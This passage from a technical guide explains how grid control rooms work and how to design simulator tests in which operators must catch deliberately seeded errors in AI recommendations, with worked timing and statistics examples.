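# Testing AI decision support with power grid operators: override, explanations under time pressure, escalation and mental workload

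## Grid control rooms and the AI tools used in them

A power grid control room is where a small team of operators runs a high-voltage network, day and night. These operators watch power flows and voltages and order or carry out the actions that keep both within safe limits. AI decision support is software that uses machine learning or AI optimisation to give them forecasts, warnings, answers or recommended actions. Companies that introduce it usually leave decisions to a person as a safeguard. Developers cannot find out whether that safeguard works by testing the software alone, because it depends, for example, on whether an operator with ten minutes left to act notices that a recommendation is wrong. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers ways to test this with real operators in a simulator. Test designers first need to know how a control room works without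 AI.

### Who does what

North America divides the work among several kinds of organisation, whose duties the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets in its reliability standards. A transmission operator is a company that runs the lines, transformers and substations in its own area. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) counts 180 transmission operators and, above them, 18 reliability coordinators. A reliability coordinator monitors a whole region and has the highest authority there, because a single company often cannot see that its trouble starts in a neighbour's grid. Transmission operators must follow its directives. The European Union gives its regional coordinators less power. Under the 2017 system operation guideline, published on EUR-Lex, they recommend actions to the transmission companies and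 must report each year how often the companies refused and why.

A mid-sized control room may have a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor, who runs the room and usually makes decisions beyond an operator's authority. Operators control most equipment remotely through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which also collects measurements from the field. Where equipment can't be controlled remotely, a field crew drives to the substation and operates the switch by hand. Much of this work relies on spoken instructions. The recipient repeats each instruction, and the person who gave it confirms that the repetition is correct.

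Most operators in the United States previously worked on line and substation crews or ran reactors and power plants aboard naval vessels. Anderson and colleagues contrast them with power system engineers, who like new algorithms and optimal results. Operators trust experience, written procedures and conversations with other people, and they expect a new tool to be extremely consistent before they rely on it.

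### Contingency analysis

Much of an operator's work concerns failures that have not happened yet. Contingency analysis repeatedly calculates which limits the grid would exceed if a given line, transformer or generator failed. First, software called a state estimator turns incoming measurements into a consistent model of the current grid. The analysis program then removes one element from the model, recalculates the power flows and compares them with the limits of the remaining elements. It restores the element and repeats the process for each case on a list, which also includes likely double failures such as two lines on the same tower. For the western United States, the list can exceed 9,000 cases per run. Under the basic rule, which engineers call "n − 1", the grid must survive the loss of any one of its n elements.

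The thorough way to do this is to solve the full alternating-current equations for every case. Faster methods use fixed factors. If line *k* fails, the flow on line *l* becomes approximately

*F_l* (after) = *F_l* + *d* × *F_k*

where *F_l* and *F_k* are the flows before the failure and *d* is the share of *k*'s flow that moves to *l*. Anderson and colleagues give an example from a simulated grid. Three parallel lines connect two substations, the third is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. An operator doing the sum mentally assumes that the survivor would take everything: 70% + 70% = 140%. The program's answer was 134.8%. If the two lines have equal limits, *d* is about 0.93, and the remaining 7% of the lost flow finds another route.

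Operators will also use this program to check AI advice, so what it misses is important. It assumes that the grid settles after a failure, so it misses instability on the way. It compares flows only with preset limits. It generally does not go on to simulate the loss of the equipment that would trip next, although blackouts spread through such successive trips. When a case fails to solve, the cause may be an error in the model or a real voltage collapse, and the operator normally phones an operations engineer at once to find out which.

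These results are the basis for NERC's main monitoring duty, the Real-time Assessment, which is an evaluation of present conditions and of conditions after a possible failure. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), guidance from one of NERC's regional bodies, stresses that a completed program run counts as an assessment only once a person has judged the results.

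### Possible actions and time limits

Operators try the cheapest remedies first. They start with switching, which means taking lines in or out of service to reroute power, or connecting capacitors to raise voltage and reactors to lower it. They then turn to redispatch, ordering some power plants to produce more and others less, which costs money because it departs from the cheapest mix of generation. The last resort is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. Anderson and colleagues sum up the operators' attitude as "Customer load is just a tool."

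How long operators have to clear a violation depends on which limit is violated. The most serious limits are interconnection reliability operating limits, where a violation can cause instability or cascading outages across a whole region. Anderson and colleagues write in one place that operators must clear such a violation within 15 minutes, and in another that 15 minutes is usual. The second statement is correct. NERC's *TOP-001-6*, the standard for transmission operators, contains no 15-minute rule. It refers to each limit's own maximum time, Tv, which can be at most 30 minutes under the definition quoted in *Order Granting Clarification* (2008) from FERC, the US federal energy regulator.

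PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern states, makes 15 minutes a firm rule in its operating manual (PJM, 2026). It gives each line several ratings. If the flow on a line exceeds its emergency rating, operators may shed load to reduce it. The load dump rating is higher, and a line should withstand that loading for at least 15 minutes without tripping.

| Situation | Time limit | Source |
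|---|---|---|
| Assessing present and post-failure conditions, North America | At least every 30 minutes | NERC |
| Running contingency analysis, European Union | At least every 15 minutes | EUR-Lex |
| Violation of an interconnection reliability operating limit | Tv of that limit, at most 30 minutes | NERC, FERC |
| Actual flow above the emergency rating | 15 minutes | PJM |
| Actual flow above the load dump rating | 5 minutes | PJM |
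| Calculated flow above the emergency rating after a failure that has not happened | 30 minutes | PJM |
| Overload after a failure, European Union | No fixed figure; as long as the equipment tolerates a temporary overload | EUR-Lex |

In practice, most North American companies run their assessment every five minutes, so they have time to fix a failed calculation before the half hour is up.

Every limit for clearing an overload is a deadline for the result, so operators have to decide earlier. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define the Last Time To Decide as the deadline minus the lead time of the action. If operators have 15 minutes and a power plant needs nine to change its output enough, they have six minutes to notice the alarm, read the AI tool's advice, check it and give the order. These six minutes are the time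 available, which runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment when action comes too late. A remote switching action leaves nearly the full 15 minutes, while a field crew an hour's drive away would arrive too late.

### One overload from alarm to completed switching

Under PJM's limits, the contingency analysis display for the three parallel lines from the earlier example marks the loss of line 1 as harmful, because line 2 would then carry 134.8% of its limit. Nothing is overloaded yet, but if the calculated flow exceeds the emergency rating, the operator has 30 minutes to bring it back down.

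The operator looks for the cause, which is the missing third line, and checks that the measurements make sense. If line 3 cannot return to service soon, the operator thinks of a nearby line whose switching would push power onto a different route and loads a snapshot of the grid into a study program to test the idea. The operator tests it first under present conditions and then against the other failures on the list, because a switching action that relieves line 2 may leave another line exposed. If the idea fails, the operator turns to redispatch, which means increasing generation at the receiving end of the lines and reducing it at the sending end.

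If the switching works in the study, the operator submits the plan to the reliability coordinator for approval, then opens the breaker through SCADA or phones a field crew, which repeats the instruction before carrying it out. New measurements arrive within seconds, and the next run of the analysis shows whether losing line 1 would still be harmful. The operator records the action and reports it to the reliability coordinator. If line 1 fails while the operator is still studying the problem, the calculated overload becomes a real one. The operator then has 15 minutes to correct it, or five if the flow is above the load dump rating.

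Large disturbances involve many more people. In June 2022, a windstorm during a heatwave in Ohio took out dozens of lines, including one at 345 kilovolts. The reliability coordinator had already cancelled 22 planned maintenance outages. After the first losses, the coordinator and the transmission operator studied the effects of further failures and ordered 500 megawatts of load shedding before those failures could happen. Anderson and colleagues describe how staff in the two control rooms talked continuously by phone and compared ratings before each action. The transmission operator reported how much load each substation could give up, and the reliability coordinator worked out where cutting it would help most. A test in which one operator works alone with an AI tool does not include this coordination.

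### How operators choose an action

In the example, the operator tried the one remedy that came to mind and would have considered a second only if it had failed. The psychologist Gary Klein found the same habit among firefighters and described it in the recognition-primed decision model. Experienced people recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones, which brings a plausible action to mind, and they rarely list options and compare them. They imagine carrying out the action and, if it seems to work, they do it. Otherwise they move on to the next idea, until one is good enough.

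Frank Greitzer and Robin Podmore adapted the model to grid operators. Cues such as alarms and display colours bring to mind a "story pattern", the operator's account of what is happening and what will follow. The operator tests the story and the remedy by mental simulation, supported by computer simulation, and then carries out a sequence of steps. Operators need the computer because intuition can't supply exact figures. Any operator knows that connecting a capacitor raises the local voltage, but it is very hard to guess by how much when the grid is in an unusual state.

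Anderson and colleagues conclude that operators probably won't use a tool if its logic or display does not support this way of working. This expectation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin, and they note that few citable sources exist on how operators use tools and that much of the knowledge is anecdotal. Mussi and colleagues, working with the French and Dutch transmission companies, report that grid engineers work in a similar way, exploring solutions by hand and verifying them by simulation.

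The model also points to a risk with AI recommendations. Operators normally get the idea for an action from their own reading of the situation, so they already have a story to check it against. When the idea comes from an AI, an operator may not have formed a story yet. They can still run the simulation, but it may then be their only check, in which case they will miss anything it leaves out.

### Kinds of AI tool and where they are in use

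For testing, the most useful way to group AI tools is by what they give the operator. Published accounts up to late 2026 show forecasts in routine use, at least one tool for choosing actions in a live control room, and language-model assistants on trial. They do not show AI switching a live transmission grid on its own.

**Forecasts** give operators numbers to plan with. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organisation that manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, describes two forecasting tools in use, which predict how much energy the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw. The shortest forecast looks two hours ahead in five-minute steps. A wrong forecast can be hard to notice because it becomes an assumption in later decisions.

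**Warnings** direct operators' attention. Researchers have proposed using AI to identify and rank dangerous contingencies since the 1970s, but Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that few if any such tools had reached control rooms. The grid's layout changes constantly, which makes valid training data hard to produce. In 2025, ERCOT was developing a detector for abnormal market prices, but it was intended for ERCOT's market staff.

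Tools that **recommend or rank actions** come closest to the operator's own judgement. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) names GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool deployed in a transmission company's control room. GridOptions sets out evidence for and against several options.

**Answers from language models** are newer. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced eGridGPT, a research initiative of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. It would connect a language model to a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, and adapt the operator's display to the question asked. GridCompanion, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, is closer to everyday use. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reported in July that grid companies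 were testing it in operational environments for tasks such as load-flow analysis. It runs on the company's own computers and can read from the control systems but not write to them, and people keep responsibility for every decision. The read-only connection prevents the tool from making a mistake directly on the grid, but an operator could still act on a wrong answer. ERCOT's review lists recommending load shedding in emergencies as a possible, more ambitious use of language models, but warns that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

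**Automatic action** has long been part of grid operation. Relays disconnect overloaded equipment and control loops adjust generators to balance supply and demand, all by fixed rules. AI agents would differ in that they plan and carry out a series of steps. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed work on such agents in power systems and three other fields. They found that validation on benchmarks falls short of what real operation demands and that human oversight of the agents is inadequate.

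PJM has ruled out autonomous operation for now. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote in October that the company was not talking about autonomous operation and that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". HyperQ, the AI tool that Khan reports is already in use, reviews new power plants' applications to connect to the grid and is not used for control room decisions.

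### Three ways of dividing the work

The same software can run in modes that leave more or less to the operator. In the first mode, AI assists by supplying information or advice, and the operator decides and acts. GridCompanion works this way. Overriding an AI tool means rejecting, changing, reversing or stopping what it recommends or does. An operator can override GridCompanion just by doing something else.

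In the second mode, the operator and the AI tool work jointly, and each can propose actions and check the other's proposals. Mussi and colleagues describe this arrangement for railways, where a dispatcher might ask the tool to validate a rescheduling plan, or might correct the tool's plan using facts the tool lacks. On the grid, such a fact could be that a crew is still working in a substation. In this mode, overriding the tool often means amending its proposal, and an operator can also make a mistake by backing down when the tool wrongly flags a problem with their plan.

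In the third, AI acts under supervision. It detects the problem, chooses a remedy and carries it out, while a person monitors its performance, adjusts its settings and can step in. To override it, the operator has to stop or reverse an action already under way, with less time and perhaps less knowledge of how the situation arose. Escalation, which means passing a problem to someone with more authority, knowledge or capacity, also matters a great deal, because the system has to hand over early enough for a person to take charge.

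A control room can switch between modes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues make choosing the mode one of the system's eight functions, so an operator may have to keep track of who is deciding as well as what is happening on the grid.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually report how often a tool is right. Mussi and colleagues argue that AI for such networks must go beyond accuracy and also be trustworthy, which includes people being able to understand its output and judge its limits. There is a simpler reason too, and a little arithmetic is enough to show it. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *c* the share of those cases that end well, and *r* the share of wrong-advice cases in which the operator rejects the advice and finds a sound alternative before the Last Time To Decide. The share of all cases that end well is then

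*P* = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Suppose two tools both have *c* = 0.99. Tool A is right 95% of the time, but its displays make errors hard to spot, so operators correct only 20% of them and *P* is about 95%. Tool B is right only 90% of the time, but it shows its reasons in a form that operators can check quickly, so they correct 80% of its errors. Its *P* is about 97%, which is higher than Tool A's even though Tool B is less accurate.

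When developers improve *p*, *r* also changes. Operators who almost never see an error may stop looking for one because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other information. The errors that remain in a good tool may also be the hardest to see, because the tool and the operator work from the same faulty measurement.

Testers have little chance to measure *r* during live operation. If a tool makes one recommendation a day and 2% are wrong, a control room receives about seven wrong ones a year, spread over several shifts and probably not during its worst emergency. To learn how operators respond to wrong advice, testers have to give it to them deliberately.

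## Setting up a test with real operators

A seeded error is a wrong or missing AI output that testers place in a scenario to see whether operators catch it. Testers have to design the rest of the test so that the result also holds on an ordinary shift. They first choose the claim to test, then the setting, the scenarios, the participants, the comparison and the data to log, because each choice limits later ones.

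### The claim

A testable claim should specify the people, the situation, the required behaviour, the deadline and the pass mark. An example is "When the tool recommends a switching action based on outdated measurements, operators reject it and order a sound alternative before the Last Time To Decide in at least 95% of cases." A claim like "The tool supports operators" is too vague to test because almost any result would fit it.

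Testers also have to justify the pass mark. *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel's paper on nuclear control rooms, describes four sources for it: an engineering requirement, an existing system that people already accept, norms from many earlier evaluations, and expert judgement. A grid company can take deadlines from its operating limits and compare the tool with its present control room, but there are too few grid studies yet to provide norms. In O'Hara and Wachtel's approach, testers start by assuming that the new design's performance is unacceptable, so an unclear result counts against it.

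### The setting

| Setting | Realism | Cost | Control over events | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop walkthrough | Low: usually no running clock and no other duties | Low: one tester, one operator | High | Checking whether operators understand the display and can find the evidence |
| Simplified simulator (Grid2Op with InteractiveAI) | Medium: the simulated grid responds, but there are few screens and roles | Medium: free software, but programming work | Highest: testers can replay identical events | Override under a time limit; comparing versions of a tool |
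| Full training simulator (such as PNNL's control room) | High: consoles, phone calls, several roles | High: room, support staff, operators off shift | Lower: conversations differ each time | The complete claim, including coordination |

In a **desktop walkthrough**, an operator goes through the tool step by step while a tester watches. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, ran one with 11 sub-tasks at the Dutch transmission company TenneT and recorded whether each operator completed each sub-task alone, completed it with help or failed. They did not test poor AI advice, but a walkthrough can include it. If operators can't find an error at a desk with unlimited time, they won't find it in six minutes, so the testers can send the display back to its developers before booking a simulator.

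Testers can build a **simplified simulator** from two open-source programs, Grid2Op and InteractiveAI. Grid2Op simulates a grid, and developers use it mainly to train and check AI agents. InteractiveAI is an operator interface from a French project on two-way assistants, which IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* describes. According to Bessa's *AINETUS*, it shows operators a live view of the grid, a history of events, notifications about risks, and AI suggestions that they can adopt. The AINETUS project joins the two programs with AI agents. The foundation LF Energy hosts the project, and its page *AINETUS* places it at the early "sandbox" stage and gives congestion as its main use so far. Testers can replace the AI agent with a script that displays prepared advice, so that they control the errors exactly. They also have to keep the clock running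 while the operator thinks, because a simulator for software agents can wait for the next decision.

A **full training simulator** also reproduces the rest of the control room. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, runs the Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, a replica control room with 16 consoles at three desks and a wall of 40 monitors. Several people can play a reliability coordinator, a transmission operator and a power plant operator at once. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) used this room to test a tool that recommends remedies for contingency analysis violations, but they had only one participant, partly because of Covid restrictions. Dognini, in *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe's energy transition*, reports that TU Delft is extending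 its "control room of the future" to test AI for congestion management with TenneT.

A realistic-looking control room does not guarantee a realistic test. O'Hara and Wachtel separate completeness (how much of the control room is reproduced), physical fidelity (whether it looks right) and functional fidelity (whether it responds correctly). The PNNL trials had a lifelike room, but the grid was a standard research network with 118 nodes. Even experienced operators can hardly recognise familiar situations on a grid they have just learned. A company's own training simulator, loaded with its own network, may therefore be a better place to test override, even if the room is less lifelike.

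The company can also reuse its training scenarios and instructors. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a regulator-certified simulator course for trainee controllers and involved expert instructors in the assessment.

### Writing a scenario with a seeded error

The invented scenario below continues the example of the three parallel lines, under PJM's time limits.

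| Part of the scenario | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Line 3 is out of service. Lines 1 and 2 each carry about 70% of their limit. Two minutes in, a neighbouring company phones to say that it is taking line 6 out of service. |
| First sign of the problem | Ten minutes in, line 1 fails. This is minute 0. Line 2 rises to 134.8% of its limit, above its emergency rating but below its load dump rating. |
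| AI advice | Within seconds, the tool recommends opening line 5 by remote control. It predicts 92% on line 2 and 88% on line 4. |
| Why the advice is wrong | The tool's data feed from the neighbour stopped ten minutes earlier, so it still counts on line 6. Without line 6, the action would push line 4 to 115%. |
| Evidence the operator could find | The phone call, the open breaker on line 6 in the SCADA diagram, the old time stamp beside the advice, and a study run on current data, which gives 115% |
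| Sound alternative | Redispatch, which takes nine minutes |
| When action comes too late | After minute 6, redispatch can no longer meet the 15-minute limit, and only load shedding remains. |
| End of the trial | The overload is gone and there is no new violation, or minute 15 has passed. |

The operator has six minutes, and the advice is on the screen for nearly all of that time. This timing is realistic for a fast tool. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a grid assistant that produces recommendations in under three seconds, probably before an operator has worked out what happened.

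Every such scenario needs a matching one in which the same advice is right. Here the testers only have to leave line 6 in service and make the neighbour's phone call about something harmless. Without the matching scenario, an operator who rejected all the tool's advice would get a perfect score. Testers need both scenarios to measure appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

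Before the test, someone who did not write the scenario should try it without knowing the answer. This pilot run shows whether the evidence is visible, whether the alternative works and whether a skilled person can finish in time. If any of these checks fails, an operator's miss may only reflect a badly written scenario.

The scenarios should also vary in difficulty. Wenskovitch and colleagues used seven, which they graded as easy, medium or hard with advice from power system engineers. The easiest involved high voltage at light load, and the hardest involved a possible blackout. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend including "error-forcing contexts", situations that make mistakes more likely. On the grid, these could include a second fault, a phone call at the wrong moment or the last hour of a night shift.

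### Types of seeded error

Different errors leave different evidence, so a good result on one does not carry over to the others.

| Error | Example | Where the operator could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The tool counts on a line that went out of service ten minutes ago. | Time stamps, SCADA diagram, study run on current data |
| Wrong grid model | The tool treats a substation as one connected point after operators have split it in two. | Switching log, measured flows that differ from the predicted ones |
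| Infeasible action | The tool recommends more output from a plant that cannot raise it in time, or switching where a crew is at work. | Plant data, work permits, a phone call |
| Silence | The tool shows no warning although the loss of one line would overload another. | Contingency analysis, alarms, the operator's own monitoring |

A wrong grid model is an obvious risk for tools that learn from simulations. At the time of the PNNL trials, the developers had trained their tool on a single network with a fixed layout. Testers can make this error much harder to catch by putting the same mistake into the operator's study program, so that its results agree with the bad advice. They should do this only if the tool and the study program share a model in real life.

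An action can pass every power flow calculation and still be infeasible, because the calculations don't include people or machinery. Including such an action in the test shows whether operators ask if anyone can carry it out.

Silence differs from the other errors because the operator has no advice to reject and has to notice the problem elsewhere. Testers therefore time the response from when the first sign appears on another display. Silence also includes a tool's failure to report its own limits. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes an AINETUS use case in which the assistant alerts the operator when data limitations prevent full autonomy. A tester could suppress that alert to reproduce this kind of failure.

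Testers should use errors the tool has actually made where they can, because invented ones may be easier to spot. A new tool has few recorded errors, but developers can provoke failures. The European project AI4REALNET, from which AINETUS comes, has an evaluation framework with 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The project also built "perturbation agents", programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test an AI's robustness. If one of these simulations leads the tool to give bad advice, testers can save that advice and show it to operators.

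### How often errors should occur

If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, a realistic test would contain one error in 50 trials. A trial at PNNL lasted roughly ten minutes (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*). At that length, one operator would need more than eight hours to complete 50 trials, and the test would show how that operator responded to a single error.

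Experimenters therefore raise the error rate. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a non-grid experiment on choosing targets with augmented-reality displays, used eight suggestions per condition, of which five were the best choice, two were second-rate and one was the worst. The experimenters varied the order across participants, told them the suggestions could be wrong, and gave them neither an accuracy figure nor feedback after each trial.

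A high error rate makes operators more suspicious than they would be at work, so the test probably overstates how many errors they would catch on shift. A reasonable compromise for grid tests is to begin with several trials of correct advice, keep errors to about one trial in five or six, and report results for each operator's first seeded error separately. That first error is closest to live operation because the operator has not yet seen the tool fail in the test. After the last trial, testers should tell operators which errors were seeded, so that they don't return to their shifts with a false idea of the tool.

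### Participants

Participants should be the operators who will use the tool, including newer and average ones. O'Hara and Wachtel warn against testing only senior staff, volunteers or crews with a good reputation, and against including anyone who helped design the system. They also say that engineers and instructors are not appropriate substitutes for operators. This advice is hard to follow when operators are scarce. PNNL's participant was a research engineer, though one with control room experience.

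Nuclear researchers have studied whether students can stand in for professional operators. They use Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that non-experts can learn to run competently within an hour (Lew, Ulrich and colleagues, 2017, *Applications of the rancor microworld nuclear power plant simulator*). Park, Boring and colleagues tested 20 professional reactor operators and 20 trained students on Rancor to learn how far the students' results apply to professionals (2022, *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*). *Novices as models of expert operators* reviews three experiments for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which students worked on simplified versions of the experts' tasks. These tasks placed comparable mental demands on the students, and the paper concludes that students can help identify workload-related safety concerns.

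This supports using students for comparisons such as the workload of two screen layouts, but it does not show that students catch the same errors as professionals. Tests of override need professionals because an operator may reject advice after remembering that the substation has never behaved that way, and students don't have that experience.

Using language models as simulated participants is cheaper still. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared them with people who rated the accuracy of news headlines. The models reproduced whether an effect existed and its direction, but not necessarily its size or how much it varied between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews such comparisons, including one in which the correlation between models' and people's survey answers varied widely. Simulated operators therefore can't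 be used to estimate a miss rate, because the estimate could be too high or too low.

Simulated participants are more useful for finding faults in the test materials. The method in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates 50 simulated people and examines their reasoning to see whether they all understand a question as its author intended. Grid testers could check a briefing or questionnaire this way before taking up operators' time. More generally, *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends using surrogates while developers are still changing a design and real participants once a system approaches deployment.

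### Comparing work with and without the tool

In the comparison condition, operators should work as they do now, with contingency analysis, the study program and the operating manual available. A test of seeded errors also needs a version of each situation without the tool, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. Suppose 70% of operators solve a scenario when given wrong advice. If 90% solve it without the tool, the advice did harm, but if only 70% do, the failures reflect the difficulty of the scenario.

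Testers can assign a different group to each condition or put the same people through every condition. Separate groups keep experience in one condition from affecting results in another, but they require many participants. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an experiment on AI in academic advising, used separate groups for this reason and, by its own calculation, needed 158 people to detect a medium-sized effect. No single control room has that many operators. Grid tests therefore usually have to measure the same people more than once, which also removes differences in skill between groups.

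The price is order effects. Wenskovitch and colleagues ran each scenario with and without the tool, but never twice on the same day. Their participant still solved one scenario from memory and put faster times in later trials down to growing familiarity with the grid. A better method is to write two scenarios of equal difficulty in different parts of the network, A and B, and to rotate them:

| Operators | First trial | Second trial |
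|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A with the tool | B without |
| 3 and 4 | A without | B with the tool |
| 5 and 6 | B with the tool | A without |
| 7 and 8 | B without | A with the tool |

Each scenario now appears equally often with and without the tool, and equally often first and second, so general improvement with practice no longer favours either condition. Rotation does not fully remove lasting effects, such as distrust after an operator has caught the tool in an error, so testers should check whether results differ between operators who had the tool first and those who had it second.

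If there isn't time for every operator to do every scenario, each can do a different selection. O'Hara and Wachtel advise giving every crew a representative mix, so that testers don't mistake a hard set of scenarios for a weak crew. In the nuclear study by Park and colleagues, each person did six of ten scenarios in random order, three with normal operation and three with a fault.

Operators can see whether they have the tool, but they should not know whether its advice is right. The tester in the room should preferably not know either, because a glance or a pause can reveal the answer.

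Training before the test should match what operators will receive when the tool goes live. If they get too little, the test measures how they cope with unfamiliar software. If the real course will include examples of AI errors, this training should too, but the examples should differ from the errors planted in the test. It is better to train each operator until they can complete practice scenarios without help than to set a fixed number of hours.

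### The data to log

The log must contain enough detail for someone who was not in the room to reconstruct each trial. It must record when the first sign of the problem appeared, when the advice appeared, the exact content of the advice, every display the operator opened, every study run, every order and phone call, and the final state of the grid. All entries must be timed by the same clock, because a one-minute error matters when operators have six minutes to act.

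Wenskovitch and colleagues wrote a script that recorded which equipment the participant operated, the new settings and the time of each power flow and contingency analysis run. They gave the live grid and the study program separate consoles. The log must also separate actions on the live grid from those in the study program, because an operator who tries out the AI's advice in the study program has not accepted it.

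The record of which displays an operator opened helps testers explain a miss. An operator who never looked at the SCADA diagram may have trusted the tool too much, while one who looked and still followed the advice may have misread the diagram. These problems need different remedies. Testers should also save the versions of the tool and the grid model, and write down the criteria for success before the first trial.

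### What eight operators can show

TenneT's GridOptions tool had eight users when Viebahn and colleagues tested it, all senior operators, and all eight took part. No larger sample existed.

Suppose testers measure each of eight operators with and without a tool and calculate the difference *D* in decision time for each person. The standardised effect is

*d* = mean of *D* / standard deviation of *D*

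and the usual paired test multiplies *d* by the square root of the number of operators. With eight people, the result is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the observed *d* exceeds about 0.84. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, which statisticians call 80% power, the true effect must be about 1.2. If the differences have a standard deviation of two minutes, the tool must save about 2.4 minutes on average, a large part of a six-minute window. Detecting half a standard deviation would take 34 operators. A finding of "no significant difference" among eight people is therefore compatible with a difference that matters a great deal in operation.

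Miss rates are harder still. If the true miss rate is *m* and the trials are independent, the chance that operators catch every error in *n* trials is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Result | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| No misses in 8 trials | 31% |
| One miss in 8 trials | 47% |
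| No misses in 24 trials | 12% |
| No misses in 59 trials | Just under 5% |
| One miss in 93 trials | Just under 5% |

If all eight operators catch a seeded error, the true miss rate could still be 31%. The example claim, with its 95% pass mark, needs 59 successes with no misses.

It is tempting to give each of the eight operators three errors and count 24 trials. But trials by one person are not independent. Someone who always checks time stamps will probably catch all three errors, and someone who never does may miss all three. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

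*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *k* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 24 trials are worth 12, and the upper bound rises from 12% to about 22%. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth only eight. When nobody misses anything, the data can't reveal *ρ*, so testers have to assume a value and should publish the bound for several.

Testing everyone who uses a tool removes the uncertainty about generalising to other users. But the same eight people can still respond differently on another night or to another error, so the bound does not shrink to zero.

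O'Hara and Wachtel accept that rigorous statistics are often not possible when a few crews face many different conditions. When samples are too small, they recommend comparing the observed results with the criteria case by case, looking for a clear safety margin and documenting the reasoning. In the grid scenario, eight operators who all reject the advice by minute 3 are stronger evidence than eight who do so seconds before minute 6. Companies that use the same tool can also run identical scenarios and pool their operators, which is the most direct way to reach 59 different people. Small tests are much better at finding faults. If 30% of operators would miss an error, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight will miss it during the test.

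## Testing whether operators can override wrong advice

Testers have to decide what counts as catching a seeded error. Clicking a reject button is not enough. In the example of the three parallel lines, an operator who rejects the tool's plan to open line 5 still has an overload on line 2 until someone orders a remedy that works.

### The five steps of an override

An operator has to notice that the advice needs checking, diagnose what is wrong with it, decide on an alternative, act on that decision and return the grid to a safe state. The table applies these steps to the example, in which the tool still treats line 6 as in service although a neighbouring company has taken it out.

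| Step | What testers measure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time until the first check that could expose the error, such as opening the SCADA diagram | The operator checks nothing, or only rereads the tool's own prediction. |
| Diagnose | Whether the operator finds the evidence and can name line 6 as the cause | A study run shows 115% on line 4, and the operator blames the study program. |
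| Decide | Time of the rejection, and whether the alternative is sound | The operator has doubts but gives in to the tool, or rejects the advice with nothing to put in its place. |
| Act | Time of the order, and any mistakes in giving it | The operator phones the wrong plant or can't get through. |
| Recover | Time at which line 2 is back within its limit, and any new violations | The redispatch is too small or starts too late. |

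Testers can check whether operators diagnosed the error by asking them straight after the trial why they rejected the advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a rejection that names the actual error a "right-reason hit". An operator who rejected the plan because they dislike opening line 5 was right by luck, and may accept the next plan built on stale data.

Testers can then count how many trials get past each step. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this outside the grid, with 36 people who each completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had explained that these checks covered only basic functions. Of 71 usable trials with a hidden error, this many got past each stage:

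| Stage | Trials |
|---|---|
| Hidden error present | 71 |
| Participant checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| The check addressed a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Participant recognised the error | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). They most often failed by checking only things unrelated to the error. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have. A grid operator makes the same mistake by rerunning a study on the outdated snapshot that caused the tool's wrong advice.

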